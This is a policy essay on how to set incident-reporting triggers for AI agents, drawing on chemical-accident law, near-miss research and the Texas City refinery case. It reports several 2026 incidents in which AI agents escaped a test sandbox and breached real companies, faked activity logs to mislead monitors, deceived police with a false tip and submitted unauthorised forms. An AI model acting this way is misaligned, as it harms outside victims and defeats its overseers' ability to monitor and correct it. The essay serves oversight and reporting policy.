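The European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2017)665* (2017) counts 421 major accidents from 2000 to 2014, or 28 a year. The Commission's next report extends the period to 2018 and gives a total of 442. Taken literally, these totals mean that Europe had only 21 major accidents in the four added years, about five a year. The Commission warned at the time that the figures for 2016 to 2018 were probably incomplete. Its later statement that major accidents "went down to 22" a year therefore compares fairly complete older years with recent ones that were probably incomplete. The United Kingdom, which had about 8% of the sites, also left the EU in between.

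Even the number of deaths for 2019 to 2022 is uncertain. The text of the Commission's report gives 40, but the figures in the chart beside it add up to 24.

From 2019 to 2022, the most common reason for reporting an accident was the quantity of dangerous substance involved, as it had been since 2000. The next most common was a government's view that others could learn from the event, followed by property damage. Thirty-five accidents met the reporting threshold of €2 million in damage on the site.

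Countries may report differently even when they use identical criteria. Each government has to decide whether an event was a major accident, and the Commission's report does not break the 62 accidents down by country, so readers cannot compare each country's accidents with its number of sites. The differences could be large, judging by the enforcement figures. Governments recorded 8,207 warnings, penalties and other coercive measures against sites from 2015 to 2018, and the Netherlands and Romania accounted for 93% of them. National authorities were probably counting different things, since it is unlikely that nearly all of Europe's badly run sites were in two countries.

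US and European accident counts are even less comparable. The CSB identified an average of 183 accidents a year, nearly 12 times the European figure, mostly because the reporting thresholds differ. The CSB's count includes accidents at sports centres and accidents that put a single worker in hospital.

### What a quantity threshold can and cannot do

A quantity threshold's main advantage is that it takes little judgement to apply. An operator who knows how much chlorine was in the tank before and after can work out whether the leak passed 1.25 tonnes, and an inspector with the same records should get the same answer. Whether a leak must be reported also doesn't depend on luck. The same faulty valve can release two tonnes of chlorine over an empty field or over a school, and other plants need to hear about the valve in either case. The threshold works because chemists know in advance how toxic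 or flammable a substance is, and because more of it is generally more dangerous.

Borderline cases still require some judgement, mainly about what counts as a release. The CCPS guide includes about 30 pages of them. In one, engineers deliberately fill a vessel with nitrogen, which displaces the air, and a contractor gets past the barriers, climbs in and dies. In another, somebody connects a nitrogen hose to workers' tools by mistake, and a worker inside a vessel collapses and dies. Only the second is a Tier 1 event, because in the first the company had planned and controlled the release.

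A quantity threshold is weakest where a small amount escapes close to people. US emergency guidance published by NOAA, the oceans and weather agency, advises protecting people up to 1.5 miles downwind of a large spill from a single one-ton chlorine cylinder on a still night. The cylinder holds less than 1.25 tonnes, so even if it empties completely, it does not meet Annex VI's quantity criterion. The accident can still qualify under the consequence criteria, for example if 170 people have to leave their homes for three hours, which makes 510 person-hours. If the police send everyone home after an hour and nobody needs hospital treatment, the accident would probably not qualify.

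Reactive chemicals are a harder problem because the danger may come from combining them. Two chemicals that are harmless apart can produce a toxic gas when mixed, and the weight of either is a poor guide to the result. Regulators can list the combinations they know about, but for the others they have to wait until a reaction has consequences.

Consequences also have the advantage of being visible to people outside the company. Deaths, hospital admissions and evacuations reach the news, which is largely how the CSB found its 1,923 accidents when the federal call centre had records of so few. A large leak over empty fields may leave nothing for a journalist to find. A quantity threshold requires the operator to report such a leak, but the authority will usually learn of it only if the operator measures the loss and passes on the figure.

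## What should trigger a report about an AI agent

The AI reporting laws now in force mostly base the duty to report on an incident's consequences, and they require far more harm than chemical laws do. A company must report even a single hospital admission to the CSB, while none of the AI agent incidents of 2026 is known to have injured anyone. Whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach therefore depended on one clause about deception in American state law and on how broadly European law defines a "serious" incident.

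### The American state laws

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. The three laws define the term identically, as Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out. It covers four kinds of event:

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which are enough to run it), or alters or copies them, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
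- A catastrophic risk comes true and does harm. The threshold for a catastrophe is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its own developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

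The breach injured nobody and cost nowhere near $1 billion, so only the deception clause could apply.

The evidence of deception grew stronger over the summer. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought deception was arguable, because the agents might just have used every available means to solve the task, and the public did not know whether they had tried to hide what they did. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Around 1,200 agents found the message board they used to share notes, and 700 joined the attack. The deception part of the clause now looks satisfied because false log entries mislead whoever is monitoring the agents, whereas sharing notes could pass for teamwork.

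The exclusion for evaluations probably does not apply either, because OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking inside a closed exercise, not false logs or an attack on a real company.

The last condition, materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena argue that a breach with limited financial harm and no injuries falls far short of mass casualties, and that almost any improvement in a model makes the possible consequences of its actions more serious. The breach arguably still qualifies, because the law's definition of catastrophic risk specifically includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and both happened here. But the definition also requires a foreseeable and material risk of harm on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion, and a company that would rather not report can always say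 that its incident fell short of that.

California's officials read the law narrowly. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, told a state hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold". At the same hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Snow's reading is not a court ruling, and the state's attorney general has opened an investigation into the breach. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier, broader bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. Governor Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024, and his office says SB 53 was designed to be updated. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which the company had once opposed, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the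 hack*.

Arnold and Llerena raise a more basic objection. The clause requires a developer to establish deception and increased risk before it owes a report, but reports exist partly to help work out whether an event involved either. A chemical plant doesn't face this problem, because it can measure a leak without knowing why the valve failed.

General American law adds few reporting triggers. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident if it is material to investors, and that every state requires notice when a breach exposes certain personal information. A company that discovers alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to disclose it if nobody lost personal data or money.

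### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces this part of the law. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to a death, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or serious harm to people's health, to property or to the environment.

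The European definition has no minimum number of victims or sum of money, so it is much wider than the American one, but it still requires harm. For the Hugging Face breach, the closest fit in the Act itself is serious harm to property, and lawyers could dispute whether copied code and stolen credentials amount to that.

The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in 2025 to help companies comply, implies that a cybersecurity breach can be a serious incident even if nobody is hurt. It sets a deadline for reporting serious breaches, including cyberattacks and cases in which a model copies its own weights to an outside system. Signing the Code is voluntary, though. OpenAI signed it, but Meta declined to when it came out.

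The Commission has also published draft guidance on incident reporting that leans towards a wider reading. The draft, as quoted by PYMNTS, defines incidents in general by their "actual or potential negative consequences". But it covers a separate duty on high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, and an incident still counts as "serious" only if it involves one of the harms in the Act.

OpenAI told the AI Office about the breach. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. One reason is that the Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it reaches the market, and most of the activity at Hugging Face came from an unreleased research model. The Commission's guidelines for general-purpose models narrow this gap by treating a model's life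 as beginning with its main training run, but a company whose agents were all unreleased could still argue that it was exempt.

### Could dollars or injuries replace tonnes?

A good substitute for a quantity in tonnes would let an operator decide on the first day whether to report. It would also cover events that did no harm but revealed a serious weakness, and it would be hard to game.

Injuries and financial losses are poor triggers for AI agent reports on all of these counts. An injury is usually obvious, but a loss often isn't, because the victim holds the records of what a break-in cost and may not know it happened. Lowering the state laws' thresholds to the CSB's level of one hospital admission or $1 million in damage would probably make few, if any, of the 2026 cases reportable. An operator could also keep the damage total under a threshold by leaving out the cost of the investigation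 or counting each victim's losses separately.

Outsiders can often see the consequences of a chemical accident, but two of the companies that Claude broke into noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them. Arnold and Llerena observe that when the consequences are large enough for everyone to see, a report adds little to what the government would have known anyway.

### Could training compute or capability?

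In AI law, the measure most like tonnes of a chemical is training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), and the EU presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ belong to its most dangerous class. A developer can calculate this figure from its own records before anything goes wrong.

Chemical accident law uses the tonnes stored at a site to decide whether the site is covered, and the tonnes that escape to decide whether an accident is reportable. However, compute can replace only the first measure. Compute describes the model and stays the same whether the agent books a flight or hacks into a hospital's network, so regulators can't use it to distinguish a reportable event from an ordinary one.

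Training compute is also a poor way to decide which models a reporting law should cover, because an agent's danger depends heavily on what it can access. The false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police came from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that better criteria would be an agent's autonomy, the setting in which it works and the tools it can use. As training methods improve, developers can also build equally capable models with less compute, and a law with a fixed compute limit would not cover those that fall below it.

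The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill that would create a federal reporting duty, counts fine-tuning and later training towards the 10²⁶ total, so a developer could not stay under the limit by splitting the work into stages. But the responsible official could only raise the limit, even though the official must consider gains in efficiency, which are a reason to lower it.

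A model's capabilities could also trigger a report. Representative Nathaniel Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would require one when a model could materially help with serious cyberattacks or with building chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. This would give the government early warning about a model, but each new top model might qualify only once, based on its test results, and the report would not cover what its agents later did. A developer could also delay the report by testing less thoroughly.

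### Could deception or loss of control?

Three of the four triggers in the FRONTIER Act require no harm: unauthorised access to model weights, loss of control of a model, and deception of the developer, which is still subject to the state laws' condition about catastrophic risk. The fourth is harm from a catastrophic risk. Sandbox escapes would most naturally count as loss of control. On an ordinary reading of that phrase, OpenAI lost control of agents that reached the internet against its wishes and spent days inside another company's systems.

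The bill doesn't define "loss of control", however. OpenAI could have replied that it was able to switch the agents off at any time and so never lost control. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, repeats the phrase without defining it. The bill helps a little by requiring a report once the developer has grounds for a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, even if the developer isn't certain.

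These labels are also hard to apply on the first day. Anthropic, for example, changed its mind about the break-ins by Claude. If the duty to report had depended on whether a model had acted against its developer's intentions, Anthropic would have reached one conclusion in July and a different one later about whether to report the same actions.

The deception trigger is also narrow. Under both the state laws and the FRONTIER Act, it applies only when a model deceives its developer. The agent that sent the false tip deceived the police, and the one that used fake identities in the UK AI Security Institute's experiment tried to deceive volunteer programmers. Neither event would count unless the agent had also misled its developer.

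Gaming is a greater worry with deception and loss of control than with injuries or compute. A company can describe an escape as a configuration error, and it can avoid finding deception by not reading its agents' reasoning. Matias and Zhang add that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results, gives models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators. If so, the most skilful deception is the least likely to be reported. Arnold and Llerena suggest treating deception and loss of control as sufficient for a report but not necessary, so that they still serve as warning signs while other events can also trigger reports.

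### Crossing a containment boundary

The American Petroleum Institute's standard counts an unplanned release even if a second barrier contains it. The equivalent for an AI agent would be any action on a system it had no permission to touch.

In October, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA wrote a similar definition in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). They describe a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set on the task, or the operator's means of oversight. It counts even if nobody outside the company is affected. They treat attacks that hijack an agent with hidden instructions separately, because the agent is then doing what it was told. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, thinks the visa applications that Claude models submitted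 to the State Department, without having been hacked, look a lot like a control incident.

The guidance is voluntary, and people could disagree about what "significant" and "uninstructed" mean in its definition. In Irregular's tests, for example, Claude had instructions to attack a fictional company, and it attacked a real one with the same name. Anthropic could argue that the attack was instructed and the target was a mistake, or equally that nobody had instructed Claude to attack a real company.

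A simpler rule would require a report whenever an agent acted on a system, unless both the agent's operator and the system's owner had given permission. The operator can list the permitted systems before a run starts, and the agencies already recommend such a list for network access where possible. An engineer can check a suspicious log entry against the list the same day, without deciding what the model intended or how much damage it did. The owner's permission matters in cases like Irregular's, where a list that included the fictional company's web address would also have included the real company's, even though the real company had never agreed to an attack.

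The rule is weaker when an agent has legitimate access to the open internet. Anyone may read the Australian Medicare statistics or upload a package to RubyGems, so a list of permitted systems would not have caught either incident. The rule would also have to cover types of action. It would not require a report when an agent read a public page, but it would when an agent got around a restriction, used credentials it had found, or submitted a real form without instructions to do so.

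The table applies the possible triggers to the main cases. It leaves out training compute because that trigger gives the same result for everything a model does.

| Case | Injury or $1 million in damage | Deception of the developer or loss of control | Action without permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | No injury; cost unclear | Probably, given the faked logs | Yes |
| Claude and three organisations | None known | Arguable | Yes |
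| RubyGems | No injury; cost unclear | Arguable | Yes, if the agents were OpenAI's, for trying to steal users' keys |
| Medicare portal | None known | Arguable | Yes, for entering non-public areas |
| Visa applications | None known | Arguable | Yes, if the rule covers submitting real forms |
| False police tip | None known | Arguable; it deceived the police | Yes, if the rule covers submitting real forms |

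Moran's bill comes closest to making this boundary a legal trigger. It would cover a model's attempts to obtain unauthorised access to tools, systems or privileges, even if they cause no harm. Its exclusion for testing could leave some of these cases unreported. A developer need not report behaviour that arose solely from an evaluation designed to elicit it, if the model was not in production use and the behaviour doesn't indicate how the model would behave in production. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the July break-ins, and a company in its position could use that to argue that the exclusion applies. The counter-argument is that a test of hacking skills in a simulation is not designed to elicit attacks on real companies.

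The easiest way to game a boundary trigger is to draw the boundary too wide. If an operator permits its agent to use "any system necessary for the task", nothing is out of bounds, which is another reason to require the owner's permission. An operator could also avoid reports by keeping poor logs, which no definition of a reportable event can fix by itself.

Neither bill had become law by the autumn. LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) page records that Moran's bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 25 June, before the Hugging Face breach. The FRONTIER Act followed in July and was still before the same committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page. If it passes, it would displace the state laws' reporting rules. In October the White House's AI task force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, but no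 statute defines "incident" for this purpose. Hoefer reports that a Pentagon official, Emil Michael, is designing the disclosure process.

### The case for narrow triggers

California's emergency office argues that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". A broad trigger takes up companies' time and could overwhelm a small agency with trivial reports. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office similarly argues that the FRONTIER Act spares smaller companies unnecessary red tape by tying coverage to heavy spending on AI. The bill's audit duties do depend on such spending, but its incident reporting duty applies to every developer above the compute limit, whatever its revenue.

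Paperwork is a weak objection to a broad trigger. Existing state laws require little more than a date and a short summary, and the CSB estimated that one of its own reports takes 15 minutes to complete. Arnold and Llerena reason that the less a report requires, the broader its trigger can be, and they would reserve narrow triggers for more demanding disclosures.

The volume of reports depends on which boundary an agent must cross to trigger one. At the rate Anthropic found in its July search, a million test runs would produce about 43 break-ins at outside organisations, and fewer reports if the company grouped runs with the same cause. An agency could handle that many reports. The rate comes from hacking tests with a faulty set-up, so it could be quite different for ordinary office tasks. Crossings inside a company's own network would be far more common. Under the federal guidance, developers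 should expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently. A sensible compromise would be individual reports when an agent reaches somebody else's system and periodic totals for crossings within the company's network, much as the API standard separates larger releases from smaller ones.

The strongest argument for a narrow trigger is that a broad one might discourage testing. In 2026 the companies that searched their test logs hardest had the most to disclose. If reports damage a company's reputation, a careful developer suffers more than a careless one. Arnold and Llerena point out that when a reporting duty arises only from a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for assessments, a company gains by doing fewer or weaker ones. They propose requiring a minimum amount of testing and letting companies submit anonymised or combined reports. Applying the trigger to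 every use of an agent would also help, because a company could not avoid it by relabelling or cancelling a test.

Any definition written now will probably need changing. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that a federal law should let an agency adjust which incidents count, because Congress can take years to amend a law even when everyone agrees, while a state legislature can do so fairly easily. The CSB issued its reporting rule 30 years after Congress asked for it, which suggests that the law should also give the agency a deadline.

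### Open models and deployers

The state laws and the FRONTIER Act make the company that trained the model responsible for reporting, whereas chemical law makes the plant's operator responsible, even if it bought the chemical from someone else. The difference matters most for open models, which anyone can download and run, because their developers have no logs of what a bank or a hospital does with them and so have nothing to report.

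Matias and Zhang therefore want incident reporting to span the whole chain from developers to the organisations that use agents. They note that people had deployed or downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026, and that half of the downloaded agents were designed to work in unconstrained environments. Moran's bill would cover part of this chain. It would include companies that substantially modify a model, such as by training it further, if the change takes the model over a threshold set by the government, but not companies that only run a model.

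A boundary trigger could apply to any operator because it doesn't depend on who trained the model. But applying it to every small business with an AI assistant would be excessive, so the government would need a minimum threshold, like the one that exempts small stocks of chlorine. The threshold might be based on how much an agent can do without human approval. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the division of responsibilities between developers, deployers and users as future work.

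Extending the duty to operators would not help with deliberate misuse. In June, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that freely available models could power a worm that adapts its strategy as it copies itself from one device to the next. Whoever released such a worm would not report it, and the model's developer might never know, so the first report would have to come from a victim. The law firm O'Melveny notes that SB 53 lets members of the public, as well as developers, report critical safety incidents. But the same definition of an incident applies to their reports, and a victim is unlikely to know whether a model deceived its developer.

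## Near misses

A reporting rule based on unauthorised actions would cover many near misses. Chemical safety engineers have collected near-miss reports for decades. Near misses happen much more often than accidents, and people at a plant can learn from one without anybody getting hurt. Governments still hear about very few of them, because European and American law mostly leaves companies to handle their own near misses.

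### Hazards, safeguards and luck

Companies often use "near miss" for three different things. The first is really a hazard, such as a corroded chlorine pipe that has not leaked yet. The second is a leak that a safeguard stops, as when a detector shuts a valve before the gas reaches anyone. The third is a leak that harms no one only by luck, as when the detector fails and the wind carries the gas over an empty field.

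The distinction between safeguards and luck also applies to AI agents. If an agent tries to open a forbidden web address and the firewall refuses the connection, a safeguard has worked. If the agent gets past the firewall and tries a stolen password that an employee happened to change that morning, the server's owner was lucky. The distinction isn't always clear. The same password change would be a safeguard if the company changed every password weekly to make stolen ones useless. A practical test is whether somebody put the obstacle there for this purpose and could expect it to work again.

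A hazard mostly needs fixing, and outsiders need to hear about it only if they might have the same one. When a safeguard works, the useful fact is how often it has to work. If a firewall misses one attempt in 1,000, ten attempts a day lead to an escape about every 100 days, while 1,000 a day lead to about one escape a day. A count of the blocked attempts is therefore more useful than a description of each. Some descriptions are still worth having, though. *Conclusions*, the closing chapter of a book on incident reporting, points out that they help explain why accidents do not occur. An event that only luck stopped deserves its own full account, because the safeguards had already failed and the next such event may end in an accident.

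### What the law requires

In the European Union, one sentence of Annex VI covers government reports of near misses. National governments "should" notify the European Commission of near misses, and of smaller accidents, that they "regard as being of particular technical interest" for preventing major accidents. Each government decides which events meet that description, and the word "should" makes the provision weaker than the duty to report major accidents.

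The European Commission reports 24 published near misses for 2019 to 2022, with nine in 2019, then seven, five and three. That is an average of six a year from about 11,000 sites. Late publication probably explains part of the decline, as it does for major accidents. Letting governments choose which near misses to publish makes sense if the purpose is teaching, since inspectors can pick out the few cases that other countries would learn from. But it makes the total useless as a measure of safety, because a country may have no published near misses either because its plants are very safe or because its officials found no cases worth sharing.

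The directive also requires operators to run an internal system for reporting and investigating near misses, particularly those in which protective measures failed. In the United States, OSHA similarly requires employers to investigate any incident that "could reasonably have resulted in" a catastrophic release. They must keep the investigation report for five years but do not have to send it to the government. An inspector can ask to see the report, but first has to know there is one. The employer also makes the first judgement about what could reasonably have happened, and a vapour cloud that did not ignite may seem minor the next day.

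### The releases before the Texas City explosion

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. Workers restarting part of the refinery had overfilled a distillation tower, a column that separates liquids by their boiling points. Emergency valves opened and sent flammable liquid into a blowdown drum, a vessel meant to catch such releases. The drum overflowed through a stack open to the air, and vapour from the liquid caught fire.

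The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) lists eight earlier serious incidents involving the same drum, from 1994 to 2004. Two led to fires. In the other six, flammable vapour formed a cloud at or near ground level. The Board's *API OSHA Recommendation* classes these six as serious near misses, because the clouds could have had catastrophic consequences if they had ignited. Workers sprayed water over at least one of the clouds, but it was mostly luck that prevented an explosion.

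One of the releases, on 12 February 1994, closely resembled the later disaster. Workers overfilled another tower in the same unit while a faulty instrument gave a false reading of the liquid level. The reading stayed at 91% while they tried for 24 hours to lower the level. Three relief valves then opened, and a large amount of vapour came out of the stack.

BP, and Amoco before it, made little use of these events. Three of the eight appeared in no BP database, and five appeared only as environmental releases. The company investigated only two as safety incidents, although the board gives the number as three elsewhere in its report. OSHA's 1992 rule requiring companies to investigate near misses probably applied to at least some of the releases that nobody investigated. Since the company didn't have to send its investigations to anyone, no outsider would have noticed they were missing.

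Smaller warnings were even more frequent. In the five years before the explosion, the liquid rose above the range of the instrument that measured it in more than three-quarters of the tower's start-ups, and in nearly half it stayed there for over an hour. Operators did not report these deviations. BP had a computer program for recording them, but nobody had turned on the feature that would have alerted managers, and the program had no upper limit for the liquid level in this tower.

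A near miss can also make people less careful. *Using Near Misses to Improve Risk Management Decisions*, a 2013 conference paper, describes research in which people took near misses as partial successes, concluded that they had overestimated the risk, and behaved more riskily afterwards. But eight releases without a disaster are weak evidence that a drum is safe, because even if each release had a one-in-ten chance of causing a disaster, there would be a 43% chance that none of the eight did.

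It is less clear that better reporting would have prevented the explosion. Since 1977 the refinery's own standards had prohibited new stacks of this kind. They also called for connecting existing drums to a closed system or a flare, which burns the vapour safely, whenever a unit underwent major changes. OSHA cited a similar drum at the refinery in 1992 but withdrew the citation in a settlement. BP's engineers proposed a flare in 2002, but the company didn't install it. At the end of 2004, the refinery had completed only a third of the follow-up actions from its incident investigations. Managers who knew about the hazard and didn't remove it might not have acted on eight well-written reports either. If an outside authority had received all eight and someone had read them together, it could have asked why the drum was still there.

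### What workers leave out

Near-miss programmes can fail at many points inside a plant. *Near-miss incident management in the chemical process industry* (Phimister et al., 2003) draws on more than 100 interviews at 20 chemical and pharmaceutical sites and divides a programme into seven stages, so that a site can find its weak ones. If every stage deals properly with 90% of the near misses that reach it, only 48% get through all seven. At 80% per stage, only 21% do. Interviews can help show where programmes break down, but they can't establish that the sites with better programmes had fewer accidents.

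People report a near miss only if they think it is worth mentioning. *Checking for Biases in Incident Reporting* (Van der Schaaf and Kanse, 2004) describes a Dutch chemical plant that seemed to have solved this problem. The plant had 200 employees, and its reporting scheme guaranteed freedom from punishment and drew about two reports a day. At that rate, it would collect 24 near misses in 12 days, as many as Europe published for four years, though the plant accepted far less serious events. But very few of the 50 reports that the researchers examined closely were about workers' own mistakes.

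To find out what was missing, they asked one of the plant's five shift crews to keep confidential diaries for 15 working days. Twenty-one of the 24 operators took part and recorded 33 of their own mistakes that they had corrected in time. They would have reported only three of these mistakes to the plant's scheme. On average, they thought the mistakes could have had consequences as serious as those of the events the scheme normally received. The crew recorded 2.2 of these mistakes per shift. If the other crews were similar and the plant ran three shifts a day, the plant had six or seven such mistakes a day, about three times the daily number of reports of all kinds.

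No operator mentioned fear or shame as reasons for not reporting, though some of the plant's managers and safety staff had expected them to be major ones. The operators wrote that the event held no lessons, that the scheme wasn't meant for such things, or that they had fixed the problem and nothing had come of it. This was one crew at a plant with an unusually good record of reporting, so the result doesn't mean that fear is rare elsewhere. At Texas City, a business plan dated eight days before the explosion listed "not reporting all incidents in fear of consequences" as a key risk. Protection from punishment might have helped there, but it would do little to increase reporting among the Dutch operators, who already had it.

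OpenAI's on-call staff seem to have made a similar judgement in June 2026, when they saw no need to stop a hacking test that had set off a security alert. They could explain the alert and could see no damage, which is roughly what the Dutch operators wrote in their diaries.

### The accident pyramid

Safety trainers often draw accidents as a pyramid, with one serious accident at the top and a wide base of near misses. The idea goes back to Herbert Heinrich, an American insurance engineer who estimated in 1931 that for every major injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents without injury. If the ratio is fixed, a company can use near misses to predict its serious accidents. Many people also infer that reducing near misses will reduce serious accidents.

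Estimates of the ratio of near misses to accidents vary enormously. *Gains from Getting Near Misses Reported*, a paper on chemical plants, puts it at about 100 near misses per accident, but says many companies receive less than one near-miss report per accident. Wei and Heim cite an estimate of up to 300 near misses for each harmful event. They also cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported incidents did no harm, or between four and five harmless incidents for each harmful one. The European database has 0.4 near misses per major accident. These figures depend heavily on what people count and what they choose to report. When near-miss reports rise at a plant, the plant may have become more dangerous, or its staff may have become more willing to report. A manager with a target for reducing near-miss reports can meet it by discouraging staff from reporting.

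Reducing the number of small events helps prevent large ones only if both have the same causes. Imagine a plant with 50 slips and cuts a year and two releases of flammable vapour. A campaign for better boots and gloves might halve the injuries and bring the total from 52 to 27, but the chance of an explosion would stay the same.

BP's managers relied on injury rates in this way. On 17 March 2005, six days before the explosion, the head of the Texas City refinery told supervisors that the year's safety performance so far "may be the best ever". Three people had died at the site the year before. The executive in charge of safety for BP's refineries told investigators that senior managers had considered stepping in further, but did not because injury rates had improved. Most workplace injuries come from common events such as falls, while a refinery can go decades between explosions, so even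 several years of low injury rates are very weak evidence about the risk of one.

The pyramid is more reliable when it includes only incidents with similar causes. The vapour releases had much the same causes as the explosion, and counting them alone would have shown which drum was dangerous. AI developers should likewise count attempts to get out of a sandbox separately from other unwanted behaviour. With a single total, a company could improve its figures by making its agents more polite, even if they tried to get out just as often.

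Developers can also repeat a near miss, which a refinery can't. If an expired password stopped an agent, engineers can rebuild the situation in a sealed environment, supply a working password and run the agent 200 times. If it copies customer records in 60 of those runs, the original event would have had roughly a 30% chance of doing harm if the password had worked. This estimate assumes that the agent behaves the same way in the copy as in reality, which is hard to guarantee because a model may recognise a test.

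### How many reports AI agents would produce

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a developer runs agents a million times a day. A monitoring tool flags 0.5% of the runs, which is 5,000. Staff check the flags and find that 2% are real attempts to cross a boundary, so the company has 100 near misses a day.

Most of the work goes into false alarms. At five minutes each, checking 5,000 flags a day would take 417 hours, which is full-time work for about 52 people. If the company skipped the checks and forwarded everything, the authority would receive 4,900 worthless reports a day. Even if better monitoring halved the false alarms, 96% of the remaining flags would still be false, because real near misses are so rare.

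Reporting each real near miss individually would mean 36,500 reports a year from one developer, more than the National Response Center receives from the entire United States. Wei and Heim warn that a very low threshold can flood a reporting system with reports of doubtful value. Many of these reports would also be repeats, since the same flaw can affect thousands of runs of a model. If the day's 100 near misses had only five causes, the company could send five reports, each with a count of the near misses it covers, and lose very little information.

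With periodic counts, a developer would report a month's 3,000 near misses in one table. To be useful, the table would also have to include the number of runs, what the agents tried to reach and what stopped them. If there were 30 million runs that month, the rate would be 100 near misses per million runs, and the authority could see whether it doubled the next month. But the rate might double for harmless reasons, such as a better monitoring tool or more hacking tests. The authority also couldn't tell from a count why the agents acted as they did.

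To learn about causes, the authority could pick 30 of the 3,000 cases at random and ask for the full records. If one cause accounts for 10% of the near misses, there is a 96% chance that at least one of the 30 will involve it. For a cause that accounts for only 1%, the chance is 26%. The authority has to pick the cases itself, because a company could choose 30 that reveal little.

A random sample would probably miss the rare events that matter most, so those need individual reports. Suppose that two of the 100 daily near misses got past every safeguard and only luck prevented harm. Reporting just these would produce 60 reports a month.

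| Form of report | Volume in a month | What it is good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every near miss | 3,000 reports | Finding rare causes | Too many to read, with many repeats |
| Only those stopped by luck | 60 reports | Studying the events closest to harm | The company judges what stopped each one |
| Periodic count | One table | Spotting trends | No causes, and sensitive to changes in monitoring |
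| Random sample | 30 full records | Finding common causes | Likely to miss rare ones |

The best arrangement is probably to combine the count, the sample and the individual reports of events stopped by luck. Six developers of this size would then send 540 documents and six tables a month, which a small office could read. These figures would not include near misses that the monitoring tool failed to flag.

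### Should near-miss reports be voluntary?

The companies that would have to file these reports prefer voluntary channels. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), it argues that formal reports should cover events above clearly defined thresholds, and that near misses generally belong in voluntary sharing schemes. It worries that broad mandatory triggers would make serious cases harder to spot and that companies would interpret vague definitions differently. It also expects companies to share less with each other if doing so could expose them to penalties or lawsuits. As evidence that voluntary sharing works, it cites an agreement its members signed in March 2025, which it says has led to concrete safety improvements,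 though it does not describe any.

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by Zaheed Kara, recommends making near-miss reports mandatory, including for events during training, testing and internal use. GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, published the brief in September, four months after the Forum's paper. Kara's main argument is that existing laws did not bring the incidents of 2026 to light. The public heard about them from companies, victims, government testers and independent researchers, and a future event could reveal an important safety failure without anyone being required to report it.

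Kara's leading example is the Hugging Face breach, in which agents took credentials and private code, so it was not a near miss. It supports a lower threshold for reporting harmful events more than it supports near-miss reporting. The warnings OpenAI had in May, June and early July are better evidence for the proposal, since they came before the breach and involved the same kind of behaviour.

They are also a reasonable test of the Forum's position. OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed its sharing agreement, which was more than a year old by then, yet Anthropic started searching its logs only after OpenAI's public announcement in July. The earlier warnings may never have gone through the Forum, or they may have gone through it without prompting Anthropic to search. But a mandatory rule might have failed too. OpenAI's incident response leaders did not know that agents were passing notes to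 one another, so they could not have reported it. A legal duty would have helped only if it had made the company pass such observations up to them.

Voluntary schemes in other industries have a mixed record. Wei and Heim describe a NASA aviation scheme that has received more than two million reports since 1975. Only 23 of 800 American railway companies joined a railway scheme modelled on it. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would behave like airlines, because competition is intense and developers have been reluctant to share technical details. Low membership is less of a problem for the Forum, which already includes most of the leading American developers, but nobody outside it can tell what its members leave out.

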